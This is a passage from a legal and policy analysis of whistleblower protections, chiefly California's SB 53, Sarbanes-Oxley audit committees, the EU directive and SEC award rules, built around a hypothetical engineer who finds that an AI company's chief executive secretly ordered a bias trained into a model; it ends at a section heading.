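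| Recipient | Anyone | Anyone, if the choice is reasonable | Journalist or member of a parliament |

The involvement of company leaders strengthens a worker's case for going to the press most under the UK rules, because fear of how those leaders would respond to an internal report can itself be grounds for doing so. Australian law gives that fear no weight, but its requirements are the easiest for a worker to check in advance. A UK worker may not know whether going to the press was reasonable until a tribunal decides, perhaps years after being dismissed.

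### Mistakes, secrets and lost evidence

Publicity is hard to reverse. If the engineer had misread the instructions, a regulator could close the case quietly, but a newspaper's correction might reach few of the story's readers. Genuine documents can also mislead. The Employment Tribunal noted that both sides agreed Stewart's emails did not in fact indicate any decision to put animals ahead of people.

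The EBU responds that independent media work under editorial standards and can be held legally accountable, which should make them "safe havens" for whistleblowers. An experienced reporter would ask the company for comment and look for a second source. These safeguards are a good reason to treat a newsroom differently from a social media account, as Australia's list of recipients does and as a British tribunal can. But "safe havens" overstates the protection, since Stewart lost her anonymity through a mistake by a journalist at the BBC, a leading public service broadcaster.

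Companies also worry about what else a disclosure would reveal. The full instructions for training a hidden loyalty into a model could help someone else do the same, and training data might contain customers' private messages. In its submission to the Australian review, *Review of tax and corporate whistleblowing in Australia* (2026), the Australian Institute of Company Directors warned of privacy, data protection and cyber security risks if the law protected workers who collect evidence. It was not discussing the press specifically, but these risks grow once documents leave the small group of people who must keep them confidential.

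Supporters of public disclosure can reply that the worker should reveal less. The engineer could tell a journalist what the model does, who ordered it and when, and quote a few lines of the instructions without handing over the training data or code. The engineer could also supply questions that bring out the bias, so the journalist could test the claim by comparing the model's answers with those of its competitors. This would not expose any secrets, though it could not prove who gave the order.

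This reply has a drawback, because a journalist who sees fewer documents is more likely to get the story wrong. The Australian limit applies to what the worker gives the journalist, not only to what the newspaper prints, so an engineer could not safely hand over everything and rely on an editor to hold back the dangerous parts. The best compromise is probably to give the journalist enough of the original instructions to show that they are real and what they required, and to leave the rest with a regulator.

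A news story can also destroy an investigation by alerting the leaders before any regulator has asked for the files. A whistleblower can guard against this by copying the evidence first, but the law may not protect the copying. Mallesons cites a 2024 decision in which the South Australian Court of Appeal held, under very similar legislation, that protection covers making a disclosure but not preparing for it.

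The AICD would prefer companies and regulators to gather the evidence after a report, through internal reviews, investigations or regulatory inquiries. That is little help to the engineer, but the institute's fallback proposal is more useful. If the law must protect copying, the AICD would limit the protection to material that workers lawfully accessed in their ordinary jobs, that is reasonably necessary for a protected report, and that they give only to an eligible recipient. The engineer could then copy the instructions for ASIC, though probably not for a newspaper. If the regulator already had a copy, the leaders would gain much less by deleting the original when the story came out.

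## California's SB 53: an internal channel that may answer to the accused

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, lets some employees report directly to the state's Attorney General. It also requires the largest AI developers to run an anonymous internal channel, with a special rule for reports that accuse company leaders. The whistleblower rules are in section 1107.1 of the state's Labor Code (FindLaw's version, current as of 1 January 2026).

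The ban on retaliation applies to every frontier developer, meaning a company that has trained or started to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Only a *large frontier developer*, whose revenue combined with its affiliates' also exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, must provide the internal channel. As of 26 January 2026, the only publicly known frontier developers were OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI was a large one, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Other companies may have crossed the thresholds since.

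The section covers reports of a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, and reports that the company has broken the act's transparency rules. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. We assume that the secret training in the running example qualifies, though slanted business advice alone probably would not.

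### Who may receive a report

Under subdivision (a), a frontier developer may not retaliate against a *covered employee* for giving information to any of these recipients, or use a policy or contract to prevent it:

- the Attorney General;
- a federal authority;
- a person with authority over the employee;
- another covered employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem.

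The section does not rank these recipients, so the employee can go to any of them first. The engineer could call the Attorney General on the first day without showing that the chief executive is guilty or that the internal channel would fail.

It is less clear what the Attorney General could do next. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the office has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken a law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, by Ganz and Koch, cites a survey in which every respondent from a frontier lab had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. Koch founded the group that ran the survey, and the article does not give the number of respondents. The article also reports that the Attorney General's office has announced it is hiring an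 AI expert.

The Institute's criticism that the external channels lack any requirement of anonymity or confidentiality is a little too harsh. Subdivision (c) lets covered employees use the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) notes that officials must keep the caller's identity confidential during the initial review. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an online copy of the whole act, shows that a covered employee's report is also exempt from public records requests. But the Attorney General may later pass the report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Before doing so, the office must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security, but the list does not include the risk to the employee.

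The Institute and *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) both note that a member of Congress may not count as a "federal authority". Luskin, a researcher at Princeton, also finds it unclear whether "Attorney General" means California's or the federal one. The rest of the act suggests it means California's, because it requires the Attorney General to send an annual report to the state's Legislature and Governor.

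Inside the company, the engineer is most clearly protected when reporting to the two accused, the chief executive and the head of post-training, because both have authority over the engineer. The compliance officer probably has no such authority, and counts as a colleague able to investigate only if the officer is also a covered employee. An independent director is not an employee and usually cannot give an engineer orders. The engineer could argue that a director shares the board's authority over everyone at the company, but the section does not settle the point.

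### Covered employees and everyone else

A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, some kinds of tampering with a model's weights, and a loss of control that kills or injures someone. The Institute thinks the definition could cover everyone who works on information security, because they protect the weights, or only part of a company's safety team. Courts may have to decide. An engineer who tests models for dangerous behaviour is probably covered, but one who prepares training data for business advice has a weaker claim to coverage.

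Other employees can rely on section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, California's general whistleblower law. It protects any employee who has reasonable cause to believe that information discloses a violation of the law. According to the Institute, the employee may report it to any government or law enforcement agency, a person with authority over the employee, or another employee who can investigate or correct the violation. The person who can investigate or correct it doesn't have to be a covered employee, so the engineer could tell the compliance officer. Contractors generally have no protection under either section.

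SB 53 expressly preserves section 1102.5, including every employee's right to report breaches of SB 53 itself. This could help the engineer more than the rules on catastrophic risk. A large frontier developer must publish and follow a safety framework, which must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification, including by insiders. If the framework required two people to approve every change to a model, and the chief executive bypassed them, the engineer could report the breach without having to claim a catastrophic risk. The company might argue that the chief executive's order was authorisation enough, but that argument would be weak if the published framework made no such exception.

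What section 1102.5 does not cover is a danger that breaks no law. Only covered employees have protection for reporting that.

### The channel's timetable

Subdivision (e) requires large frontier developers to provide "a reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must give the employee monthly updates on its investigation and any action it has taken. It must also share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter.

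The Institute considers the quarterly sharing the channel's most important feature, because the board learns what worries employees and can check how the channel is working. The EU directive has no comparable duty. If the engineer's compliance officer buried a report to please the chief executive, the company would break the law by keeping it from the innocent directors.

But they might hear of it late. Suppose the company counts by calendar quarters and last shared its reports on 15 January 2027. If the engineer reports on 1 February, the company could wait until 30 June to tell the board, almost five months later, by which time the evidence might be gone. The engineer would receive monthly updates in the meantime, but the compliance officer would probably write them.

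### What the exclusion clause does

Under the exclusion clause, subdivision (e)(2)(B), if a covered employee "has alleged wrongdoing by an officer or director" in a disclosure or response, the duty to share quarterly "shall not apply with respect to that officer or director".

Whether the chief executive sees the report therefore depends on whom the employee accuses. If the engineer attaches the training data but names nobody, the company must share the report with all its officers and directors, including the chief executive. The same is true if investigators discover the chief executive's role, because the clause requires an allegation by a covered employee. An engineer who has read the instructions can avoid this by naming the chief executive in the first report. The second engineer, who has seen only the model's slanted answers, cannot honestly make that accusation, so that report would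 go to the person who may have ordered the bias.

The chief executive could still see a report that names them. The clause removes a duty to share it with them but does not forbid sharing it. The drafters could have written a ban, as they did in subdivisions (a) and (b), which list things that a developer "shall not" do. A compliance officer who forwarded the engineer's report to the chief executive would break no express rule in subdivision (e).

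Some summaries make the clause sound stronger than it is. In its July 2025 staff analysis of the bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described sharing with the accused officer as "prohibited", but the enacted text does not contain that word. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), a law firm's guide, describes an exception for leaders "implicated in the alleged wrongdoing". This could include a leader whom only the investigators suspect, while the statute requires the employee's own allegation. The guide also refers to sharing summaries, but the statute refers to the disclosures and responses themselves, whose details could identify the employee.

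An employee could still argue in court that the act bans a process that delivers complaints to the people they accuse. The act calls for a liberal construction that serves its purposes, and such a process is hard to call reasonable. The committee's summary gives this argument a little support. But the argument would help the engineer only after the chief executive had read the report, so it is a poor basis for choosing a channel.

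The clause also covers only "that officer or director". The company *must* still show the report to every officer and director the engineer has not accused. That includes the chief financial officer and the general counsel, if they are officers, even though they may owe their jobs to the chief executive. It also includes any director who is a close friend of the chief executive. The compliance officer who receives the report still answers to the chief executive, and no rule stops any of these people from passing it on.

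If the engineer accused every officer and director, the company would not have to share the report with any of them, and the section provides no substitute recipient. The engineer has to guess how far the wrongdoing extends. A guilty person left out of the accusation may receive the report, and accusing too many people may keep it from an honest director who would have acted.

### What a "reasonable" process leaves open

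The act does not define "reasonable" or specify who should run the channel. The Institute worries that a company could give the job to its in-house lawyers, whose duty is to the company, or to an executive who might be the subject of a report. The arrangement in the running example may therefore be lawful. There are ways to make such a channel independent of management, but SB 53 does not require any of them.

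Anonymity is also hard to preserve. The Institute thinks companies will often be able to work out who wrote a report, especially if only covered employees can use the channel, which leaves fewer possible authors. In the engineer's case, access logs might narrow the search to three people. The act does not expressly forbid the company from trying to identify the author. A regulator fined Barclays' chief executive over his search for the author of a letter, but banking is closely supervised. An engineer in California would have to argue that the search itself was retaliation, or that it made the reporting process unreasonable.

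Luskin notes that the law requires anonymity for internal reports but not confidentiality. Anonymity helps only while the company does not know the reporter's name. If the engineer has to reveal their name to explain the training data, section 1107.1 does not require the compliance officer to keep it from the chief executive.

The penalties for a bad channel are small for a company with revenue above $500 million. The act's civil penalty of up to $1 million covers failures such as not publishing a required document, not reporting an incident or not following the company's own framework. It does not cover the duty to run the channel. The Institute puts the Labor Commissioner's maximum fine for whistleblower violations at $10,000.

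SB 53 does more for an employee who suffers retaliation. Once the employee shows that protected reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. A court can order temporary relief and must consider whether refusing it would discourage other employees from reporting. An appeal does not suspend the order. Luskin criticizes the section for not specifying back pay or damages, although the Institute expects successful employees to get damages under existing law.

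### Honest reports without protection

A covered employee may use the channel if they believe "in good faith" that the information indicates a danger or a breach, but subdivision (a) protects them from retaliation only if they have "reasonable cause to believe" it. Good faith requires honesty, while reasonable cause also requires facts that would persuade a reasonable person. The Institute concludes that an employee could use the channel properly and still have no claim under subdivision (a) if the company identified and punished them.

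The first engineer has the written instructions and should pass both tests. The second engineer might pass only the first test. An employer would argue that a reasonable person would have looked for an innocent explanation of the model's answers. Accused leaders may also have hidden the evidence that would have turned an honest suspicion into a reasonable belief. The second engineer could reduce the risk of failing the second test by checking the model's behavior systematically before reporting and describing only the results.

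The standard is harsh, but less so than some critics suggest. Subdivision (a) protects covered employees who report a *danger*, which need not have caused harm yet. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, an investigation for the San Francisco Public Press, states that reports made before any harm occurs generally have no protection. The mistake probably comes from the definition of critical safety incidents, most of which require actual harm. That definition helps decide who is a covered employee, but does not limit what they may report. Whistleblowers also need only reasonable cause, not proof, although Winshell quotes Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, as saying they would need "a crystal ball" to prove how much damage a risk would cause.

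Rosenberg's underlying complaint is fair, though. Estimating whether an untested failure could kill 50 people is very hard, and the Institute expects the uncertainty to discourage reports. Business groups dislike the same vagueness for the opposite reason. In a joint letter, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet argued that researchers often disagree about what counts as a risk and that companies need a bright line. They preferred existing law, which ties protection to illegal conduct. That standard is clearer, but it doesn't cover dangers that break no law.

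### No protected route to the public

Subdivision (a) does not include journalists, campaign groups or members of the public among its recipients. The law's text does not protect employees who "warn the public", although Luskin describes it as doing so. The Institute confirms that the law does not explicitly protect public disclosure, even when danger is imminent. The Institute describes Section 1102.5 as also limited to disclosures to public bodies and people inside the company.

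SB 53 has no provision like those in European, British and Australian law that protect whistleblowers who go public under certain conditions. It would not protect the engineer for going to a newspaper, even if the Attorney General had not responded to a report for two years or the engineer could prove that the chief executive had destroyed the evidence. The engineer could report again to a different agency, or look for protection in some other law.

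The omission matters more because the Attorney General may lack a clear power to act. Public disclosure carries risks, such as leaked trade secrets. Those risks are a good reason to set conditions on disclosure, as other countries do, but a weaker reason to provide no route for it.

### How the channel changed between drafts

According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the 27 March 2025 version of the bill already kept quarterly reports from accused leaders and included the anonymous process and monthly updates. The Legislature later changed who could use the channel and which companies had to provide one.

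| | March 2025 | July 2025 | Enacted in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use the channel | All employees | All employees | Covered employees |
| Which companies must provide it | Those that trained a model using at least $100 million of computing power | Those above 10^26 operations, to which a committee added revenue over $100 million | Those above 10^26 operations with revenue over $500 million |
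| Deaths or serious injuries needed for a reportable risk | More than 100 | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Protected colleague | Any employee able to investigate | Any employee able to investigate | Only a covered employee able to investigate |
| Accused officers and directors | Outside the quarterly sharing | Outside the quarterly sharing | Outside the quarterly sharing |

Some of the changes strengthened the bill. By July the drafters had added "a person with authority over the employee" as a protected recipient, and the final version halved the casualty threshold. It also extended the ban on retaliation to frontier developers below the revenue threshold. But limiting protection to covered employees excluded many potential reporters, and requiring the investigating colleague to be a covered employee too made it harder to know whom to tell.

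Outside evaluators lost their protection. The July version would have barred developers from using contracts to stop organisations that assess catastrophic risks from reporting to the Attorney General, a federal authority or the developer itself. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) noted in its September analysis that auditors and red-teamers, who attack models to find their weaknesses, would lose whistleblower protection. Ganz and Koch see this as a serious loss because outside evaluators do not have the same conflicts of interest as a company's staff. An evaluator who found the hidden bias might also be less afraid of the chief executive than the engineer would be.

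The legislation tracker FastDemocracy lists amendments to SB 53 on 2 and 5 September. At a hearing on 11 September, the chair of the Assembly committee, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said the bill had returned because it had been "substantially amended" since July, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). A spokesman for state senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, told reporters that the changes followed discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* reports that Wiener could not recall many of the details, so it is hard to tell who asked for which change.

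Sunny Gandhi of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower version to Winshell. Gandhi argued that protecting too many people would increase the number who might use the law unfairly against companies, and that developers had legitimate worries about trade secrets and public exposure. These worries do not justify closing the internal channel to most employees, because a report that stays inside the company reveals nothing to outsiders. They are not a much better reason to restrict reports to the Attorney General, because those reports are exempt from public records requests. Gandhi's argument is strongest against a right to go to the press, which the final law does not give anyone.

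Anthropic, an AI developer that supported the bill, praised its "clear whistleblower protections". The business groups called them an unnecessary special rule for one industry. In their letter, as the committee reproduces it, they discuss the vague threshold and existing law but not what happens when a report accuses an executive. Most published criticism from the other side also focuses on who is protected and for which risks. The Institute's concern about an executive running the channel is an exception.

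### The first official figures

From 1 January 2027, the act requires the Attorney General to report annually on covered employees' disclosures. The figures must be anonymised and aggregated, and must not compromise an employee's confidentiality. They could show whether employees are using the external route, but the act does not require the Attorney General to count how many disclosures accuse an officer or director. The figures will also exclude internal disclosures that never reach the state.

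By the same date, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. Its review could change which companies need a channel, but it does not cover the definition of a covered employee or the exclusion clause. Wiener said in November 2025 that he had no plans to update the law.

Federal action could also weaken SB 53. Winshell reports that in December 2025 President Trump ordered the US attorney general to sue to overturn state AI regulations. SB 53 also does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. An engineer whose evidence comes from work on a federal contract should therefore have a lawyer check the contract's terms before deciding whom to report to.

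## Making the internal channel independent of management

SB 53 lets a company choose who runs its internal channel, so it can choose an executive whom a report might accuse. One remedy is to keep reports inside the company but take the channel out of the executives' control. People who favour this accept the employers' argument that a company can often fix a problem faster than a regulator can, but they say the report must reach someone who can overrule the chief executive and does not owe their job to the chief executive.

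That person also needs money to investigate and the authority to act on the findings. The laws that come closest to providing all of this are mostly about finance.

### Audit committees under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

An audit committee is a group of directors who oversee a company's accounts and its outside auditors. In 2002, after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Section 301 of the Act, now part of § 78j–1 of the U.S. Code, made these committees responsible for employees' complaints as well.

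Every member of the committee must be an independent director. Apart from their pay as directors, members may not take fees from the company, and they may not otherwise be "affiliated" with it. The committee must set up procedures for receiving, keeping and dealing with complaints about accounting and auditing, including a confidential and anonymous route for employees. It can hire its own lawyers and other advisers, and the company must pay them what the committee thinks appropriate.

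In the running example, tracing the hidden bias to particular training data takes skill, and a chief executive who controlled the budget could refuse to pay for an outside expert. A committee with the power to spend could hire the expert and bill the company.

Stock exchanges must refuse to list a company that breaks these rules, but the company first gets a chance to correct the fault.

The engineer would still have trouble using this route. Section 301 covers complaints about accounting and auditing, so a complaint that a model flatters its makers would not qualify unless the company had also misled its auditors about, say, the lawsuits it expects. A privately held developer does not need such a committee. And the committee only has to establish the procedures. It could lawfully let the compliance department open the letters, in which case the engineer's report would again go to someone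 who answers to the chief executive.

The same part of the U.S. Code lets outside auditors bypass guilty leaders. An audit firm that finds signs of an illegal act must determine whether the act probably happened and, unless the matter is clearly trivial, tell the appropriate managers and make sure the audit committee knows. If the act has a material effect on the accounts, the company still does not deal with it, and the firm expects to resign or depart from its standard audit report as a result, the firm must report to the full board.

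The board has one business day to notify the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, and to send the auditors a copy of the notice. If no copy arrives, the auditors must give the SEC their own report within another business day, even if they resign. The U.S. Code shields them from private lawsuits over what they write in it, and the SEC can fine an audit firm that wilfully fails to report.

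A guilty board therefore cannot stop the process by doing nothing, because the auditors go to the SEC if the board stays silent. The internal channels described so far have no comparable step.

### The EU's impartial person

The EU directive covers many more subjects than accounting, but it is vaguer about independence. Article 9 requires the company to designate an "impartial person or department" to follow up on reports. Recital 56 lets the choice depend on the company's structure, but calls for independence and no conflict of interest in every case. A compliance officer would struggle to meet that standard when the report accuses a chief executive who can dismiss the officer.

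In smaller companies, however, the recital allows an officer with other duties, such as the chief financial officer or the head of human resources, to do the job if that officer is "well placed to report directly to the organisational head". That direct access is useful when the report accuses a regional sales manager, but the engineer wants to avoid it. The recital also lists a member of the board, who would be a better choice here.

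Article 9 does not name a substitute when a report accuses the designated person or their boss. The engineer could argue that nobody is impartial about their own employer's chief executive, but a court would probably consider the argument only after the report had gone wrong. A company can avoid this at little expense by naming an independent director in advance to receive any report about senior executives.

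An organization can also have a third party run the channel. Article 8(5) of the EU directive allows this under the same safeguards, and Recital 54 suggests platform providers, outside lawyers, auditors, and representatives of trade unions or employees.

An outside operator makes some kinds of interference harder. For example, the chief executive could not search its mailbox or casually ask its staff who had sent a report. But the operator must pass the report to someone at the company who can act on it, and if its contract names the compliance officer, the engineer has gained very little. Managers may also be free to cancel the contract. A law firm that hopes for more work from the chief executive has reason to avoid offending them. A union representative may have less reason to do so, but would probably know less about post-training. Article 8(1) can give workers some influence over the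 choice, since national law may require companies to agree the channel with the social partners (representatives of employers and workers).

Independent directors are also more useful as recipients because Article 4 of the directive protects board members, including non-executive ones, when they report breaches themselves. A director who believed the engineer but lost the vote could report the matter to a regulator with the same protection as an employee.

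### Barclays and the whistleblowers' champion

Since March 2016, the rules of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority have required large banks and insurers to appoint a whistleblowers' champion, who should normally be a non-executive director. The champion oversees the independence and effectiveness of the firm's whistleblowing procedures but does not have to handle individual reports.

Barclays' chief executive, Jes Staley, tried to identify who wrote an anonymous letter that arrived in June 2016, three months after that duty took effect. One copy went straight to a board member, so the report started outside management's control, as advocates of an independent channel would want, but Staley soon had a copy too.

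An independent recipient was not enough because nothing effective stopped the letter from reaching the person it criticised. A champion who oversees procedures can also do little about a search that nobody mentions to the board. Two simple rules would have addressed these problems more directly. One would forbid anyone to pass a report to the person it accuses without an independent director's prior agreement. The other would require the security team to refuse any request to identify a whistleblower, whoever made it, and to inform that director at once. SB 53's exclusion clause contains neither rule and only lifts the duty to share a report with the accused leader.

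### The Offenbach general counsel

A report can also fail because nobody finishes the investigation. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes a case from the labour court in Offenbach, Germany, about a lawyer who had been general counsel of a large corporate group for more than twelve years. In October 2023 a whistleblower reported irregularities at a subsidiary. The general counsel and the group's compliance officer were both involved in the internal investigation, which departed from the company's procedure in several ways. More than eleven months later there was still no final report. The delay was discovered only when outside auditors examined the annual accounts.

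After an external investigation in 2025, the company dismissed the general counsel without notice and, in case that failed, with notice. The court rejected the dismissal without notice because the company had missed the two-week deadline and because the judges saw the failings as poor performance and organisation that did not justify immediate removal. They upheld the dismissal with notice and held that the company did not have to warn him first. The compliance officer's formal responsibility for handling reports did not excuse the general counsel. A general counsel who sees an investigation stray from the rules must step in or escalate the problem, even if the employment contract does not mention this duty.

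*Judges Crack Down on Inaction and Falsehoods in German Employment Cases* (2026), a short news summary, dates the ruling to 2025. It says the report concerned a precious-metals recycling business and that the company had to set aside €457.7 million. These details need some caution because the summary calls the lawyer the compliance officer, which conflicts with the law firm's fuller account.

The ruling gives senior lawyers a good reason to investigate reports promptly. But it would help the engineer less than it seems to, because it was the employer that punished the delay. A chief executive who had ordered the wrongdoing would be more likely to welcome an unfinished investigation than to dismiss the general counsel for it. Nothing in the law firm's account suggests that the group's leaders were guilty.

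The EU directive's deadlines would not necessarily expose this kind of drift either, because a company can meet them by telling the whistleblower that it is still deciding what to do. Only outside auditors noticed the problem at Offenbach, which is an argument for regularly giving someone outside management a list of open cases.

### The SEC's 120-day rule

Compliance staff and directors often learn about wrongdoing from other people's reports. Because the SEC pays awards to whistleblowers whose information leads to successful enforcement, a compliance officer has an incentive to take an employee's report straight to the SEC and claim the money, without giving the company a chance to investigate. Before adopting its award rules, the SEC (2011) received more than 240 comment letters and about 1,300 form letters on the draft, from both companies and whistleblower groups.

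The outcome appears in eCFR's *§ 240.21F-4 Other definitions*, the online text of the federal rule. Some people normally cannot get an award for what they learn through their position. They include:

- officers and directors who hear allegations from someone else or through the company's reporting process;
- employees whose main duties are compliance or internal audit;
- outside firms that do compliance, audit or investigative work for the company.

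The rule governs awards, so a compliance officer may still report to the SEC on the first day. The officer would not be eligible for an award, however, unless one of three exceptions applies.

| Exception | What the person needs | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial injury | A reasonable basis to believe that telling the SEC is necessary to prevent conduct likely to cause substantial injury to the finances or property of the company or its investors | Uncertain, because harm to users does not count by itself |
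| Obstruction | A reasonable basis to believe that the company is engaging in conduct that will impede an investigation | Met if the leaders are deleting training records, but probably not if they merely could |
| 120 days | At least 120 days since telling the audit committee, the chief legal or compliance officer, or a supervisor, or since learning of the matter if one of them evidently knew already | Likely to be met after four months, because the chief executive knew |

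The 120-day exception can, oddly, excuse a compliance officer from reporting internally because a guilty leader already knows about the wrongdoing. Suppose the engineer shows the written instructions to the compliance officer on 1 February 2027, and they reveal that the officer's own supervisor, the chief executive, already knows about the secret training. The officer does not have to warn anybody and could qualify for an award by going to the SEC 120 days later, on 1 June. If the documents had not shown who knew, the officer would have had to tell someone on the list first. The audit committee would be the sensible choice, but a report to a guilty supervisor would also satisfy the rule.

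The obstruction exception matters because four months is a long time to leave evidence with the people who created it. It resembles New York's exception for evidence that an employer would destroy, but it applies only if the company is already doing something to impede an investigation. An officer who discovered that the records of one training run had disappeared could go to the SEC the same day and still hope for an award.

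For the engineer, who found the instructions in the course of ordinary work, the 120 days are a grace period. If an employee reports internally and then goes to the SEC within that time, the SEC uses the date of the internal report, so a colleague who goes to the SEC in between does not count as having reported first. The employee can also get credit for the company's findings if it investigates and gives them to the SEC. The rules in the eCFR reward people for telling the company first without taking anything from those who go straight to the regulator, which seems a better way to encourage internal reports than threatening to remove their protection.

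Lawyers are in a harder position. The rule separately excludes information gained through privileged communications or through representing a client, and the three exceptions do not apply to those exclusions. A general counsel would have to rely on the rules of professional conduct that sometimes allow lawyers to disclose a client's wrongdoing. All of this also depends on a breach of securities law, so the engineer's case would qualify only if, for instance, the company had lied to investors about how it trained its models.

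### What AI companies have promised

Most AI developers have no legal duty to give an independent body control over safety reports, so much depends on their own policies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks. In the October 2024 version, Anthropic promised employees an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer, a senior official. Reports about that officer's own conduct were to go to one or more board members.

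This is the right kind of rule, but it was narrow. It covered breaches of a single policy, and the special route depended on the conduct of one officer. The engineer would need the same route to report the chief executive.

A written policy that lets employees report to the board also protects those who use it. Markus Greimers, the Munich hospital auditor, lost his case partly because he had bypassed his superiors and gone to the supervisory board. It would be hard to accuse an engineer of disloyalty for doing the same if the company had told employees to send such reports to the board.

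Other companies' published documents suggest that independent checks are rare. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve AI companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median overall score was 18%, and the best, Anthropic's, was 34%. Seven companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was also zero. The frameworks often did not make clear who made the final decision on safety matters or who could veto it.

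These frameworks are not whistleblowing policies, and a company may do more than it writes down, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. Some may have improved their frameworks since. But an internal auditor or risk officer with a line to the board is an obvious person to receive a report against executives, and few of the companies had committed to having one. The gap does not look hard to close, since a company that copied the best practice of its competitors on every governance criterion would have scored 75%, against a median of 20%.

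Outside auditors may soon be more common. Reuters reported in December 2026 that the White House said Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. The commitments are voluntary.

Whether auditors and safety teams help someone like the engineer will depend on whom they answer to. If the chief executive hires the auditors, decides what they examine and receives their findings, they could spend weeks at the company without hearing about the secret training. Financial auditing offers a better model. The audit committee appoints the auditors and sets their pay, and the auditors must report to the SEC if the board ignores a serious illegal act. The January standards could copy that arrangement by having AI auditors report to independent directors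 and giving employees a confidential way to contact the auditors. A safety team inside the company would need similar access to the directors, since its members can be fired as easily as the engineer.

### When founders control the board

A channel that ends with the board is only as independent as the directors, and the founders of many technology companies have a large say in choosing them. Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public is a useful test because the company has tried to divide that power. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company files before listing its shares in the United States, is dated 26 October. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the filing proposes five classes of common stock, one of which the public can buy.

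Anthropic's seven co-founders would hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through a single special share. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, would elect most of the directors, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). The chief executive and the president are both co-founders.

If the running example took place at a company with this structure, and the accused chief executive were one of the founders, the engineer would have a better chance than at most founder-led companies. A majority of the directors would owe their seats to the trust, so they could investigate the chief executive without risking their own positions at the next shareholder vote. The founders also hold their special share jointly. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* reports that the seven own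 roughly equal stakes. It describes the plan as part of a wider pattern in technology companies, citing Mark Zuckerberg at Meta and Evan Spiegel at Snap as founders with super-voting rights. But an accused founder at Anthropic would need the support of the others. They might give it after years of working together, and two of them are brother and sister.

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the filing by a writer on AI, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. That is less of a drawback here, because a chief executive who secretly manipulates the company's product is a governance problem. In June, before the public filing, Fortune (2026) pointed out a different weakness, that a supermajority of investors could terminate the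 trust.

If Mowshowitz is right about the employees, their loyalties could decide the outcome. Something similar happened in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, he was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. The board had the legal power to dismiss him but could not make the decision last. It had also told employees very little about its reasons. Directors acting on the engineer's report could show employees the written instructions, which might make it easier to keep them on their side.

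Leaders can also try to renegotiate the structure. OpenAI reached an agreement about its governance with state attorneys general in October 2025. A critic quoted by Fortune would not be surprised if the company asked them to modify the agreement because the structure got in the way of a stock market listing. This is speculation, but an engineer should check that a safeguard still exists before relying on it.

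A stock exchange listing would bring Anthropic under the Sarbanes-Oxley rules on audit committees, and its executives could not sit on that committee. But the independence test in the U.S. Code is based on a member's fees and affiliations, not on who elected the member. At a company where one founder controls the election of directors, a committee member could meet every requirement, pursue a complaint against the founder and lose the seat at the next annual meeting.

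No internal procedure can fully solve this when the accused founder controls the company, because the founder can replace whoever runs it. A good channel can still get the evidence to a director before the founder hears of it, and that director may be willing to go to a regulator. It would be safer for the company to bind itself to send any report against a controlling founder to a regulator if the board has not acted by a fixed date, so that the outcome does not depend on the director's courage. Financial auditors have a similar duty to go to the SEC when a board stays silent.

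## What the evidence shows about reports that accuse leaders

When the SEC introduced its award rules in 2011, companies feared that employees would take complaints straight to the regulator and stop using internal channels. Those who want employees to be free to go directly to a regulator fear that employees who must tell the company first will often tell nobody. Surveys, hotline records and collections of past cases partly test both predictions. Most of this evidence concerns misconduct in general, so it is much weaker on chief executives than on ordinary staff.

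### Most people try the company first

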